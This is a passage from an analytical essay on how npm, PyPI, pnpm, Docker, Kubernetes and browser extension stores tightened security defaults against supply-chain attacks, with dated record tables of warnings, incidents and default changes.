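Python developers face a milder version of the same problem. Most Python packages come as wheels, which are prebuilt archives that normally run no code during installation. Others come only as source packages, and pip, the standard installer, has to run code from the package to build them on the user's machine. In 2012 a developer asked that pip stop executing arbitrary code from the internet, but in mid-2026 it still did so by default. The option `--only-binary :all:` stops pip from installing source packages.

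Robert considers the risk "neutralised in practice by wheels", which is true for accidents and for popular packages. But the publisher decides whether to upload a wheel, so an attacker can offer a new package only as source. pip will then build it, running the attacker's code, for anyone who installs it.

Some other languages never had the problem. Go, for instance, does not run a dependency's code when downloading it. Go was designed this way from the start, so it is not an example of a norm tightening, and it is not evidence of how quickly a vendor will change a default that people already rely on.

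### The record

The record lists npm and pnpm separately because they changed on different dates. It includes pip as a practice that has not changed. "By" and empty cells mean the same as in the record for piped installers.

The January 2015 warning is rimrafall, a demonstration package. Saccone's report cites it along with a security researcher's article about it, published the next day. The record lists eslint-scope as npm's first serious incident because hostile code ran on developers' machines, even though npm found no proof that tokens were stolen. Someone who requires proven theft would choose a later date, September 2025 at the latest. The last row is empty because npm and pnpm each keep a setting, with "dangerously" in its name, that allows every script again.

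| Date | npm install scripts | pnpm install scripts | Python source packages (pip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common use | By January 2016 | By January 2025 | By 2012 |
| First public warning | By January 2015 | By January 2015, about npm | By 2012 |
| First serious incident | By July 2018 (eslint-scope) | By January 2025 (rspack) | Unknown |
| First opt-in defence | By March 2016 (`--ignore-scripts`) | Unknown | Unknown (`--only-binary`) |
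| Change of default | 8 July 2026 (npm 12) | 7 January 2025 (pnpm 10) | |
| Removal of the old behaviour | | | |

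## Package registries and the right to publish

Blocking install scripts limits what a malicious release can do when it is installed. A registry can also control who may release a package and how quickly the release reaches users. For years npm and PyPI let anyone open an account, claim an unused name and publish under it with only a password, and made each new version available worldwide within seconds.

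### Left-pad and event-stream

In March 2016, the developer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from the npm registry after npm gave the name of one of them, kik, to the messaging company Kik. Another was left-pad, eleven lines of code that pad text to a given length. Thousands of projects used it, mostly through other packages, and their installations failed until npm restored it about two hours later.

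Within about a week of left-pad's removal, npm stopped publishers from removing a version on their own once it had been public for 24 hours. It later extended that window to 72 hours. npm took ten years to change its default for install scripts, but it acted quickly here because left-pad's removal had broken a great many projects at once and the new rule didn't burden most publishers.

In 2018 Dominic Tarr handed his package event-stream, which he no longer used, to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The package had 1.5 million weekly downloads, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). The new maintainer added a dependency with hidden code that stole cryptocurrency from users of one wallet program, and nobody noticed for more than a month. A stronger login would not have prevented the theft, because Tarr had given the thief the right to publish.

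### A second factor, and the tokens that skip it

Stolen passwords were easier to address. npm had offered two-factor login since 2017 and PyPI since 2019, but few npm users had turned it on by 2022. That year GitHub began requiring it for maintainers of the most used npm packages. GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022) promised easier publishing with security keys and a safer way to recover a locked account before the requirement reached all of these maintainers. PyPI also started with its most important projects in 2022, then required a second factor from every publisher starting in January 2024.

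Some second factors can be phished. If a publisher types a six-digit code into a fake login page, the attacker can enter it on the real site seconds later. Attackers took over the npm packages chalk and debug this way in September 2025. A security key prevents this because it responds only to the genuine site. By the end of 2025, just over half of PyPI's active users had a second factor that resists phishing, according to PyPI (2025).

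Automated publishing left a larger gap. Many projects release new versions from a build server, which can't tap a security key, so the registries let it use a token instead. Anyone who copies the token can publish too. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone published malicious versions with stolen credentials. In six, the attacker had only a token and never needed to log in.

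### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with proof of where a build is running:

1. The maintainer tells the registry once which code repository may publish the package, and which workflow file (the build server's instructions) it must use.
2. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement naming the repository and the workflow.
3. The registry checks the signature and compares the statement with what the maintainer registered.
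4. If they match, the registry issues a token that works only for that project and soon expires.
5. The workflow uploads the release with this token.

An attacker who copies the project's stored secrets the next day finds nothing that can publish.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. npm followed in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used it, and it accounted for over 20 percent of the files uploaded to PyPI in 2025. Developers created more than 130,000 new PyPI projects that year, so most projects still published in other ways.

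For npm, the closest figure in Santos-Grueiro's study is the share of packages with provenance, a signed record of the build that produced a release. npm normally adds this record when a project uses trusted publishing, though projects can also create one without it. Among packages that release regularly, 51 percent of popular ones and 26 percent of randomly chosen ones had provenance.

### Where trusted publishing fails

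Adopting trusted publishing does not by itself turn off older ways to publish. Axios had adopted it before the attack of March 2026, but the attackers controlled the lead maintainer's account and used it to publish. After Shai-Hulud, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, had already warned that someone who takes over an account can edit or remove the trusted-publishing setting. It called the method "not yet ready for adoption in critical projects".

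Maintainers can also set a package to refuse all tokens. Santos-Grueiro calculates that this setting would have stopped 20 of the 41 malicious releases in the 12 attacks, because those 20 were published with a stolen token alone. It would not have stopped the other 21, which came from a taken-over account.

Attackers can also corrupt the build itself. In December 2024, attackers used the project's own workflow to release two malicious versions of ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, then uploaded two more with an old token that nobody had revoked. Santos-Grueiro also found that attackers had published 119 malicious versions across 46 npm packages through the projects' own trusted publishers. As with ChainDrop, such releases can carry valid provenance, but valid provenance is not evidence that the code is safe.

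Since November 2025, pnpm has offered a setting, still off by default, that uses these records to refuse a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. It would have flagged both malicious versions of axios, but it also blocks fixes that honest maintainers publish by hand. In Santos-Grueiro's test, 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages failed to install with the setting on, 14 of them because of a single security fix, version 6.3.1 of the semver package.

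### GitHub closes the older routes

When npm added trusted publishing, GitHub meant to let adoption "grow organically". It gave up that approach in September 2025, after Shai-Hulud, and announced that npm would allow only three ways to publish: from a maintainer's computer with two-factor authentication, with a token valid for at most seven days, or through trusted publishing.

The first change was milder than the plan. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that from mid-October new publishing tokens would expire after seven days by default instead of 30, but publishers could still choose up to 90 days, where previously there had been no maximum. In December GitHub revoked classic tokens, an older kind that did not expire, and made two-factor authentication the default for new packages. Gooding (2026), in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic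 Tokens*, called the migration "rocky" and reported that it had disrupted maintainers' work.

In May 2026 npm added staged publishing, which projects have to opt into. The build server uploads a finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*. This also works with trusted publishing, so an attacker who corrupts the build still needs a person's approval. Since September, maintainers have had to wait for a malware scan to finish before approving a staged package, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

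The remaining shortcut is a type of token that skips the second factor. In July 2026 GitHub announced that it would restrict these tokens in two steps. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) reports that the first step took effect on 31 July. The tokens can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's trusted-publishing settings. The second step, planned for January 2027, will stop them from publishing directly. They will then only be able to read private packages and stage releases for a person to approve. As of 5 December 2026, a stolen token of this type could still publish directly.

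GitHub has also made stolen accounts less useful. Since June 2026, npm has made a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours after its email address changes or someone logs in with a recovery code. The axios attackers had changed the maintainer's email address, so this rule might have stopped them or forced them to skip that step.

These changes at npm all followed attacks, but PyPI restricted uploads before any known abuse. Since July 2026 it has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old, so an attacker can't add a malicious file to a version that people already trust. Seth Larson of PyPI, quoted in *A quote from Seth Larson* (Willison, 2026), knew of no attack that had used this method. The restriction affects few publishers, which probably made it easier to introduce early.

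### Waiting a day

A release delay, or cooldown, makes a tool ignore new versions until they reach a certain age. Delays were first used to avoid broken builds. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update tool Renovate added one in 2019 because npm publishers could still withdraw a release in its first 72 hours.

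In September 2025, pnpm added an optional delay on installing new releases as a security measure, and Yarn, Bun and npm followed within six months (Nesbitt 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). pnpm 11 made a one-day wait the default in April 2026. Users can set the wait to zero, and pnpm's command for repairing known vulnerabilities exempts the corrected versions from it (Kochan, *pnpm 11.0*).

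Waiting a day before installing new releases could block many attacks like the 12 that Santos-Grueiro studied. Those attacks involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. If an attacker published one at noon on Monday and the registry removed it shortly after three, a tool that ignores releases less than a day old would never install it.

| Minimum age of a release | Malicious releases kept out |
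|---|---|
| None | 0 of 41 |
| One day | 36 of 41 (88 percent) |
| Seven days | 40 of 41 (98 percent) |

The one-day wait would have blocked every malicious release in 10 of the 12 attacks. That count may be slightly low, because only the latest possible removal time is known for about half of the releases. But the sample contains only attacks with stolen credentials, and even a week's wait would not have stopped the event-stream attacker. In the same study's broader count of 4,229 malicious npm versions, 76 percent had a published security advisory within a day.

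These figures assume a strict wait, but pnpm 11 doesn't enforce one by default. If no release that fits the request is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. The default should still usually help, because most projects accept a range of versions and so have an older one to fall back on. Users who set the delay themselves get a strict wait.

Few projects chose a delay before it became the default. Dependabot began offering one in July 2025, and by the end of April 2026 only 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied had used it. Of the 75 that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so because a checking tool had flagged the missing setting. None of the 135 had dropped it entirely by the end of the study. GitHub made a three-day delay the default in July 2026.

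### Who installs it first?

If everyone waits a day before installing a new release, perhaps nobody will discover an attack until the day is over. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait are relying on others to get hacked first. William Woodruff, the engineer whose November 2025 essay popularised cooldowns, replied that they rely instead on security companies, which scan new packages and have a financial reason to find malware quickly. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports both sides.

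The reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognise in the package itself. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) says the malicious axios versions were discovered about three hours after release. Datadog sells such scanning, but Santos-Grueiro's removal times support the same conclusion.

Those times cannot show how attacks would change if most people waited. insanitybit (2025) makes this objection in *on dependency cooldowns* and suggests that an attacker could get around a delay by reporting a vulnerability in the old version, so that people rush to install the malicious "fix". Datadog expects patient attackers to write code that stays inactive until the wait is over. A scanner may still find such code, but nobody will see it misbehave in the meantime. The 88 percent is therefore a good estimate for past attacks but probably too high for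 future ones.

Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every new release in a queue, so that scanners and volunteers could examine it before anyone else installed it. This would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. Debian, a version of Linux, makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better, but thought instant publication would be hard to take away now that developers expect it. In the discussion under Brockmeier's article, a developer called taladar wrote that someone who maintains a chain of three or four small packages, each needing the latest version of the one before, would have to work around the delay at every link. Urgent security fixes would also need a way to skip the queue, which attackers would try to use.

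npm's scan of staged packages is a small version of Paterson's queue. It guarantees that a scanner looks first, but only for projects that have opted in to staging.

### The record

The record treats passwords, tokens and new releases as separate practices. It omits left-pad and event-stream because neither involved a stolen credential. Where a change covered only some packages or tokens, the cell lists which ones. The last cell in npm's token column is empty because January 2027 is only a target, and pnpm's last cell is empty because users can still turn off the wait on new releases.

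| Date | Publishing to npm with a password alone | Publishing to PyPI with a password alone | npm tokens that skip the second factor | Installing new releases at once (pnpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common use | By March 2016 | By 2012 | By July 2018 | By January 2025 |
| First public warning | Unknown | Unknown | By March 2016, about stored logins | By September 2025 |
| First serious incident | By July 2018 (eslint-scope) | Unknown | By December 2024 (rspack) | By January 2025 (rspack) |
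| First opt-in defence | October 2017 | 2019 | By July 2025 (trusted publishing) | September 2025 |
| Change of default | 2022 for the most used packages, December 2025 for new ones | January 2024 | October 2025 (shorter life for new tokens) | April 2026 (pnpm 11) |
| Removal of the old behaviour | Unknown | January 2024 | | |

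## Container images

A package from npm or PyPI normally runs with all of its user's permissions. Containers have more limits by default, and in 2016 Docker, the company whose software made them popular, tightened those limits for everyone. The same release added an option to stop programs in containers from running as the host machine's administrator, but it was off by default and remained so in late 2026.

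### What a container shares with its host

A container is a running copy of the program in an image. The operating system isolates the container from the rest of the machine. When someone types `docker run nginx`, Docker looks for an image named `nginx` on the machine. If there is none, it downloads one from Docker Hub, its public registry, and starts the web server inside without prompting the user to decide whether to trust the publisher.

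The separation between containers depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, but containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, called the host. Sharing a kernel lets containers start quickly and use few resources, but a flaw in the kernel can let a program in one container reach the host and every other container there. On Macs and Windows PCs, Docker Desktop adds a barrier by running Linux containers inside a virtual machine. Developers now use containers to confine AI agents too.

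A program in a container runs as root, the Linux administrator account, unless the image's author or the user chooses another account. Berta's *Kernel capabilities in Docker* explains that this is also root on the host. The container's limits normally stop the program from using that authority outside. But it can act as root on the host if it escapes, or in any host folder that someone shared when starting the container. Docker's security guide warns that a user can even share the host's entire file system, which the container can then change without restriction.

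### The limits that everyone received

Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, and Docker gives each container only a short list of them. By default, root inside a container can't load code into the kernel, mount a disk or restart the machine.

In February 2016, Docker 1.10 added a filter on system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file. The filter uses the Linux feature seccomp and applies to every container unless the user turns it off or starts the container in "privileged" mode, which removes most limits. Docker wanted a usable default that wasn't too restrictive. The filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, and Docker's documentation calls it "moderately protective". The blocked calls include those that set the host's clock or replace its kernel, which few programs need to do, so most users had no reason to notice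 the change.

### The defences left switched off

Docker 1.10 also introduced user namespaces, which give a container its own set of user numbers. When they are enabled, root inside the container might be user 231072 on the host, an account with no privileges there. The program has most of root's usual powers inside the container but loses them if it escapes.

Critics had been asking for a feature like this. When CMSWire raised the objection in June 2015, Docker replied that it was not really a security hole. TechCentral.ie's *Docker responds to criticism with rootless run time* (2016) called it one of the longest-standing criticisms of the product. Yet when raesene upgraded to the new version, the feature was off (*Docker User Namespaces*, 2016).

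User namespaces also leave Docker's background program running as root. Rootless mode, which became stable in December 2020, runs both that program and the containers without root privileges. Users have to turn it on, and until version 29.5 in May 2026 it did not properly support containers that use the host's network directly.

The third optional defence, Content Trust, which Docker introduced in 2015, checked who had published an image. Publishers could sign their images, and users who set `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1` could download only signed ones. By July 2025, fewer than 0.05 percent of downloads from Docker Hub used it, according to Docker (2025).

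Docker then began to retire the system, whose underlying software no longer had maintainers. The signing certificates for official images started to expire in August 2025, so downloads of those images would begin to fail for people who still had the check on. Docker's workaround was to turn the check off. Docker has scheduled the full shutdown for 8 December 2026. Microsoft's *Container registry content trust deprecation* gives March 2028 as the date for removing the system from Microsoft's registry.

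Newer signing tools, Cosign and Notation, store signatures beside the image in the registry. They are easier to run than the system they replace because they need no separate signing service. But the defence is still optional, because an organisation has to set up another tool to block unsigned images.

### Malicious images on Docker Hub

Around May 2017, someone opened a Docker Hub account called docker123321 and uploaded 17 malicious images to it over the following months. Several had the names of popular programs, such as `tomcat` and `mysql`. According to Kromtech's *Cryptojacking invades cloud. How modern containerization trend is exploited by attackers* (2018), some of the images gave the attacker remote control of the host, and others used its processor to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. The attacker's wallet had received 544.74 Monero, worth about $90,000.

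Users complained on GitHub and Twitter, partly because Docker Hub had no convenient way to report an image. Docker removed all 17 images on 10 May 2018, after the security company Fortinet published a report on them. By then they had more than five million downloads.

That figure does not show how many users were deceived. Threatpost notes that the researchers could not tell how often anyone had run the images. Kromtech also describes attackers searching the internet for container servers with no password and making them download malicious images. This would explain how some of the docker123321 images could edit the host's system files, since a container can do that only if whoever starts it shares the host's folders with it. User namespaces would have helped little on such a server, because an attacker who controls Docker can switch them off for a particular container.

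People kept distributing mining images after one account was removed. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found 30 mining images with 20 million downloads across ten accounts. Flare's *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub* describes another 64 images, uploaded in mid-2021, with about 6.5 million downloads.

Images from honest publishers are also at risk. On 25 April 2019, Docker discovered an intruder in a Docker Hub database with data from about 190,000 accounts. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached Docker Hub, grabbed keys and tokens* reports that the data included some scrambled passwords, along with tokens that connected Docker Hub to users' code on GitHub and Bitbucket. Docker Hub used those connections to build images automatically, so a thief with the right token might have been able to change an image's contents. Docker revoked the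 tokens and reset passwords. Dark Reading's *Docker Forces Password Reset for 190,000 Accounts After Breach* (2019) advised owners to check their images for tampering.

In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into the trusted image of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone who downloaded certain versions during a period of just over three days may have had passwords and access keys stolen. A scanner on a build server often has access to such secrets, so the malicious code did not have to escape from its container to steal them.

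### Escapes through runc

Docker normally starts containers with a small program called runc, as does Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. In February 2019 researchers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious container overwrite the host's copy of runc and take over the host as root. In November 2025 runc's maintainers disclosed three more flaws that allowed a full escape from the container. According to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025), one of them came from an incomplete fix for another 2019 flaw. Docker released a corrected version on 5 November, the day of the public notice.

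In *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes, recommends updating runc. It lists user namespaces and running as an ordinary user among the other ways to reduce the danger. User namespaces would also have blocked the February 2019 attack. After each disclosure, people who had turned on this optional defence were therefore safer while they waited to update than those who relied on the default. CNCF also reports that two industry groups are working on secure default settings for programs like runc, but they have not finished.

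### Kubernetes leaves the choice to administrators

Many organisations start containers through Kubernetes rather than by hand. CNCF (2026) found that 82 percent of container users ran Kubernetes in production, up from 66 percent in 2023. Kubernetes could therefore impose stricter limits than Docker does, even if Docker didn't change.

Kubernetes first tried to restrict containers with a feature called Pod Security Policy. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together, and administrators could write rules that every pod had to meet, such as not running as root. The feature was off by default, and if an administrator turned it on before writing and assigning any policies, Kubernetes refused to create new pods. Which policy applied also depended on the permissions of the user or program that created the pod, so administrators had trouble predicting the result. The project announced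 in April 2021 that it would remove the feature, and did so in August 2022.

The replacement, Pod Security Standards, has three fixed levels:

| Level | What a pod may do |
|---|---|
| Privileged | Anything, including full access to the host |
| Baseline | Run as root, but not use the best-known routes to the host, such as shared host folders |
| Restricted | Run only as an ordinary user, with almost no capabilities and a system-call filter |

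An administrator picks a level for each section of the system by adding a label. The label can also make Kubernetes warn about violations without blocking them, so a team can find out what would break before enforcing the level. Sections without a label get the Privileged level, so the new design made strict limits easier to adopt but didn't change the default.

Docker applied a seccomp filter to containers by default, but Kubernetes 1.27, released in April 2023, still ran pods without one unless an administrator or the pod's author asked for it. A developer who tested a container with Docker and then moved it to Kubernetes could lose that protection without changing any setting.

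OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, assigns each project a range of high user IDs. By default, it runs the project's containers under one of those IDs instead of as root. Many images from Docker Hub fail there because they need to write to folders that only root can change. They run only after someone adjusts the folder permissions or an administrator grants an exception.

OpenShift shows that a large platform can refuse to run containers as root by default and keep its customers. But Red Hat made this choice for a commercial product that it supports, and early enough that customers built their systems around it. Like the Go language, OpenShift started with a safe default, so it is not an example of a default that was tightened later.

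### Does breakage explain the root default?

Docker has good reason to fear that turning on user namespaces would break things. *Isolate containers with a user namespace* explains that containers can no longer use the host's network directly, and some storage add-ons stop working. A container may be unable to write to a shared folder because the files belong to a different user ID. Turning the setting on also hides an installation's existing images and containers.

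Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026, showed how Docker weighs such trade-offs. A program could open a socket, or communication channel, to the kernel's encryption functions and use it to alter the copies of files that Linux keeps in memory for the whole machine. Docker's default settings let containers open this type of socket.

Docker blocked it two days later. Programs can also open sockets through an older system call, `socketcall`, whose details the seccomp filter can't inspect, so Docker blocked that call completely. This cut many 32-bit programs off from the network, including tools for running games (Docker, 2026). On 6 May Docker allowed `socketcall` again and used two other Linux security features, AppArmor and SELinux, to refuse only the dangerous type of socket. On machines where neither feature was active, programs could again open that type of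 socket through `socketcall`. On 16 November, Docker's default settings also began to block obsolete types of socket (Docker's *release notes*, 2026).

When an attack was public and Docker expected little to break, it tightened a default within days. Five days later, after users' programs had failed, it removed part of the protection. This fits the breakage explanation well, since user namespaces would disrupt more common setups and no comparable emergency has forced Docker to enable them by default.

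Surveys of root use are weaker evidence. In its 2021 report on container use, the security company Sysdig found that 58 percent of its customers' containers ran as root. Help Net Security's *Most containers are running as root, which increases runtime security risk* adds that only a small portion, such as security tools, should do so. The 58 percent figure doesn't measure how many containers would break. Many images run as root by default, only because the author never named another user, and with user namespaces on, most of those programs could still run as root inside the container. The survey is also nearly six years old and covers one company's customers, who probably pay more attention to security than most.

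Breakage also doesn't explain why new installations have the old default. They have no existing images to hide, and Docker recommends that people who want user namespaces turn them on at that point. Docker could have changed the default for new installations and left old ones alone. Lack of pressure is probably the rest of the explanation. Researchers brought the runc flaws to light, and user namespaces would mostly not have prevented the best-known attacks, which relied on unprotected servers or stolen secrets.

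### Safer images instead of stricter containers

More recently, Docker has worked on what goes inside the container. In May 2025 it launched Docker Hardened Images, which leave out software that a program doesn't need and come with signatures and a list of their contents. That December, Docker (2025) made more than 1,000 of them free to use and share. Businesses can still pay for extras such as faster security fixes.

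These hardened images generally run as an ordinary user, so a developer who builds on one avoids running as root without changing Docker's settings. Offering them breaks little, because nobody has to switch. But developers have to opt in, since `docker run nginx` still fetches the ordinary image. The hardened images also don't protect users from a stranger's image, which can still run as root.

### The record

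The record lists the system-call filter, which became a default, separately from three practices that did not change. Docker123321 is listed under root because some of its images altered the host's system files, and under unsigned images because nobody had vouched for their publisher. "By" and empty cells mean the same as in the earlier records.

| Date | Unfiltered system calls (Docker) | Container root as host root (Docker) | Images without a signature check (Docker) | Pods without security limits (Kubernetes) |
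|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common use | By June 2015 | By June 2015 | By June 2015 | By 2023 |
| First public warning | Unknown | By June 2015 | Unknown | Unknown |
| First serious incident | Unknown | By May 2018 (docker123321) | By May 2018 (docker123321) | Unknown |
| First opt-in defence | Unknown | February 2016 (user namespaces) | 2015 (Content Trust) | By April 2021 (Pod Security Policy) |
| Change of default | February 2016 (Docker 1.10) | | | |
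| Removal of the old behaviour | | | | |

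## Browser extensions

A browser maker has more control over third-party code than Docker or Kubernetes does, because it usually also runs the extension store and sets the store's rules. Google and Mozilla have used that control several times since 2014 to tighten a default for nearly all their users. Google's first change took effect within seven months of its announcement, while its most ambitious one took almost seven years.

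### What an extension can see

A browser extension is a program that adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking or page translation. Its author lists the access it needs in a file called the manifest. A grammar checker has to read what people type on any site, so its author requests access to every site, and the user grants it when installing the extension.

With that access, the extension can run a script in each page. The script can read and change whatever the logged-in user sees, including private messages and bank balances. AI agents that operate browsers often need similar access. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) describes two ways for an extension to steal a password. The extension can read the password from the page or, with a further permission, from the request the browser is about to send. An encrypted connection doesn't help, because the extension reads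 the request before it leaves the browser.

An extension can't open a password manager's store of passwords. Someone who hijacks an extension gets only the permissions it already has, which isn't much of a limit if those permissions cover every site.

### Updates from a new owner

Chrome updates extensions automatically, usually without telling the user. This delivers security fixes quickly, but a user who trusted an extension when they installed it may later be running different code written by someone else.

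The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing idle tabs, had about two million users when its developer sold it in 2020. Under the new owner, an update added code that loaded a script from an outside server. Google removed the extension and disabled it on users' computers in February 2021. As with the npm package event-stream, the original author had handed over the right to publish.

Cyberhaven, a company that helps businesses prevent data leaks, lost control of its browser extension in December 2024. An employee followed a link in an email that appeared to come from Google's store and authorised a malicious app to manage the company's extensions. The employee used two-step login, but the app got its permission through Google's real authorisation page and never needed the password. On 25 December the attackers published an update that collected login data, mainly for Facebook advertising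 accounts. The update was available for about a day to the extension's roughly 400,000 users. The same campaign hit more than 30 other extensions.

In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a tool for web developers with 1.6 million installs. It was sending the names of the sites its users visited to an outside server, according to *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, 2026). A month later, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described extensions that stole cryptocurrency and passwords. They affected 80,000 people, according to *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (TechSpot, 2026).

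### Extensions that arrive with other software

Google's first big change addressed extensions that were installed without users' consent. Many Windows programs came with an extension, and Chrome was supposed to ask users whether they wanted it. Google's *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions* (Kay, 2013) explained that malicious programs were bypassing this prompt. The extensions they installed changed browser settings, such as the page that opens in a new tab, and were a leading cause of complaints from Windows users.

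Google planned to limit Chrome on Windows to extensions from its own store starting in January 2014, but VentureBeat reports that developers asked for more time. The block began on 27 May and could also disable extensions that users had already installed from elsewhere (Kay, 2014, *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions*). A year later, *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Leichtling, 2015) reported that requests for help with removing unwanted extensions had fallen by 75 percent. The figure is Google's own and counts requests for help rather than infections, but so large a drop is hard to explain without the new rule.

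Google had exempted Chrome's developer channel, an early test version, from the rule so that programmers could opt out. Malware then switched users to that version without their consent. Google ended the exemption in May 2015 and planned to extend the rule to Macs that July. Developers can still load an extension they are working on, and an organisation's administrators can install extensions by policy.

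Some silent installation continued despite the rule. *Sneaky malware can force rogue extensions onto Chrome and Edge* (Cubbins, September 2026) describes malware that adds extensions without consent to steal passwords and banking details.

### Firefox requires a signature

Mozilla had the same problem with Firefox but didn't want its store to be the only source of extensions. Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (February 2015) announced a compromise. Developers could still distribute extensions from their own websites, but they first had to send each one to Mozilla, which would run mostly automatic checks and add a digital signature. The standard version of Firefox would refuse unsigned extensions and have no setting to allow them.

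The announcement drew 364 comments. Some readers welcomed it, but others objected to needing Mozilla's approval for extensions they had written for themselves, and one wrote "Goodbye Firefox". In *Firefox to require extensions be signed by addons.mozilla.org*, Hoffman-Andrews (2015) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote that signing created a "central chokepoint". Governments or advertisers could press Mozilla to withdraw an extension, and users would have nowhere else to get it.

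Many developers asked for a way to turn off the signing requirement. Mozilla's *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) replied that tens of millions of people had extensions they had never knowingly accepted. It argued that a program that could add an extension without permission could also turn off the requirement, then claim that the user had chosen to. Chrome's experience with its developer channel suggests that Mozilla was right about this. But that doesn't answer Hoffman-Andrews's objection, because signing did give Mozilla the power he was worried about.

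Mozilla had planned to warn users for 12 weeks and then block unsigned extensions completely. Firefox 40 began the warnings in August 2015, and Firefox 43 blocked unsigned extensions by default that December, but users could override the block in a setting. Mozilla postponed the end of the override to version 46, partly to give developers time to finish the change. Mozilla's *Add-ons/Extension Signing* records a further delay to version 47, but the override ended in version 48, released in August 2016, according to its *Add-on signing in Firefox*. People can still run unsigned extensions in special editions of Firefox, including those for developers and for organisations that update slowly, according to its *Signing and distributing your add-on*.

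### The install button on other websites

When Google blocked Chrome extensions from outside the store, it suggested that developers use inline installation instead. This let visitors install an extension from the store by clicking a button on the developer's website, without going to the store's page. Google had introduced it in 2011 and was still recommending it in May 2015.

Three months later, Chromium Blog's *Protecting users from deceptive inline installation* (2015) reported that dishonest sites and advertisements were using the inline installation button to trick people into installing extensions. One advertisement looked like a software update but led to an extension. Google disabled the button for extensions linked to such tricks and left it on for the rest.

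Chromium Blog's *Further protecting users from deceptive or confusing inline installation* (2018) reports that complaints had fallen by 65 percent since this partial measure began. Fewer than 3 percent of extensions still used deceptive methods, but these generated 90 percent more complaints on average than other extensions. Google then stopped trying to separate deceptive uses of the install button from legitimate ones. According to its *Inline-installation deprecation migration FAQ*, it turned off the button for new extensions on 12 June 2018 and for all others on 12 September. Visitors who clicked it went to the store's page instead.

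### Site access that users can restrict

Until October 2018, a Chrome user who disliked an extension's access to every site could only remove the extension, as gHacks' *Chrome 70 features option to restrict extension access* explains. Chrome 70 let users choose whether an extension could run only when they clicked it, only on sites they chose, or on every site it requested, as Google's *User controls for host permissions* describes.

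The new controls were opt-in, so an extension kept the access it had requested unless the user restricted it. In *Extensions platform vision*, Google expected to make site access optional by default in early 2021. A post in *MV3 broad host permissions question*, a discussion among extension developers, describes the plan as changing the default from "On all sites" to "On click". In 2025 Chrome still granted extensions access to the sites they requested on installation. The stricter default would have interrupted legitimate extensions too. For example, a grammar checker would have done nothing on a new site until the user clicked it.

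### What Manifest V3 changed

*Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (Chromium Blog, 1 October 2018) announced the site controls and a third version of the manifest format, Manifest V3, due in 2019. It also announced an immediate ban on deliberately unreadable code in the store, because more than 70 percent of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions that Google blocked contained it.

Under Manifest V2, an extension could pass Google's review and later download a script that no reviewer had seen. The Great Suspender did this. Manifest V3 requires developers to include all of an extension's code in the package they submit, so that Google can inspect it.

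V3 also changed how extensions block web traffic. A V2 ad blocker could examine each request a page made and decide whether to block it. A V3 ad blocker instead gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google argued that this was faster and more private, since the ad blocker no longer had to see every request.

Developers of ad blockers objected. Raymond Hill, who wrote uBlock Origin, argued that a fixed list of rules could not do everything his program did. Chrome also limited the number of rules, though Google raised the limit after complaints. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so critics suspected the security argument was an excuse. EFF added that V3 would do little against data theft, because an extension with the right permission could still watch requests even though it could no longer block them in the old way.

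Chrome dropped V2 extensions years later than planned. Google released V3 around the end of 2020, and in 2021 it set January 2023 as the date when Chrome would stop running V2 extensions. It suspended that plan in December 2022 and announced a new one in November 2023. Chrome's standard version began disabling V2 extensions in October 2024. Users could turn them back on at first, but not by mid-2025.

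### How well the store's review works

The ban on remote code helps only if reviewers recognise malicious code in the extensions they review. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), Hsu, Tran and Fass examined the store's history from July 2020 to May 2023, before Chrome switched off V2. They collected 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware and 15,404 removed for breaking other rules, and added up their user counts at the time of removal.

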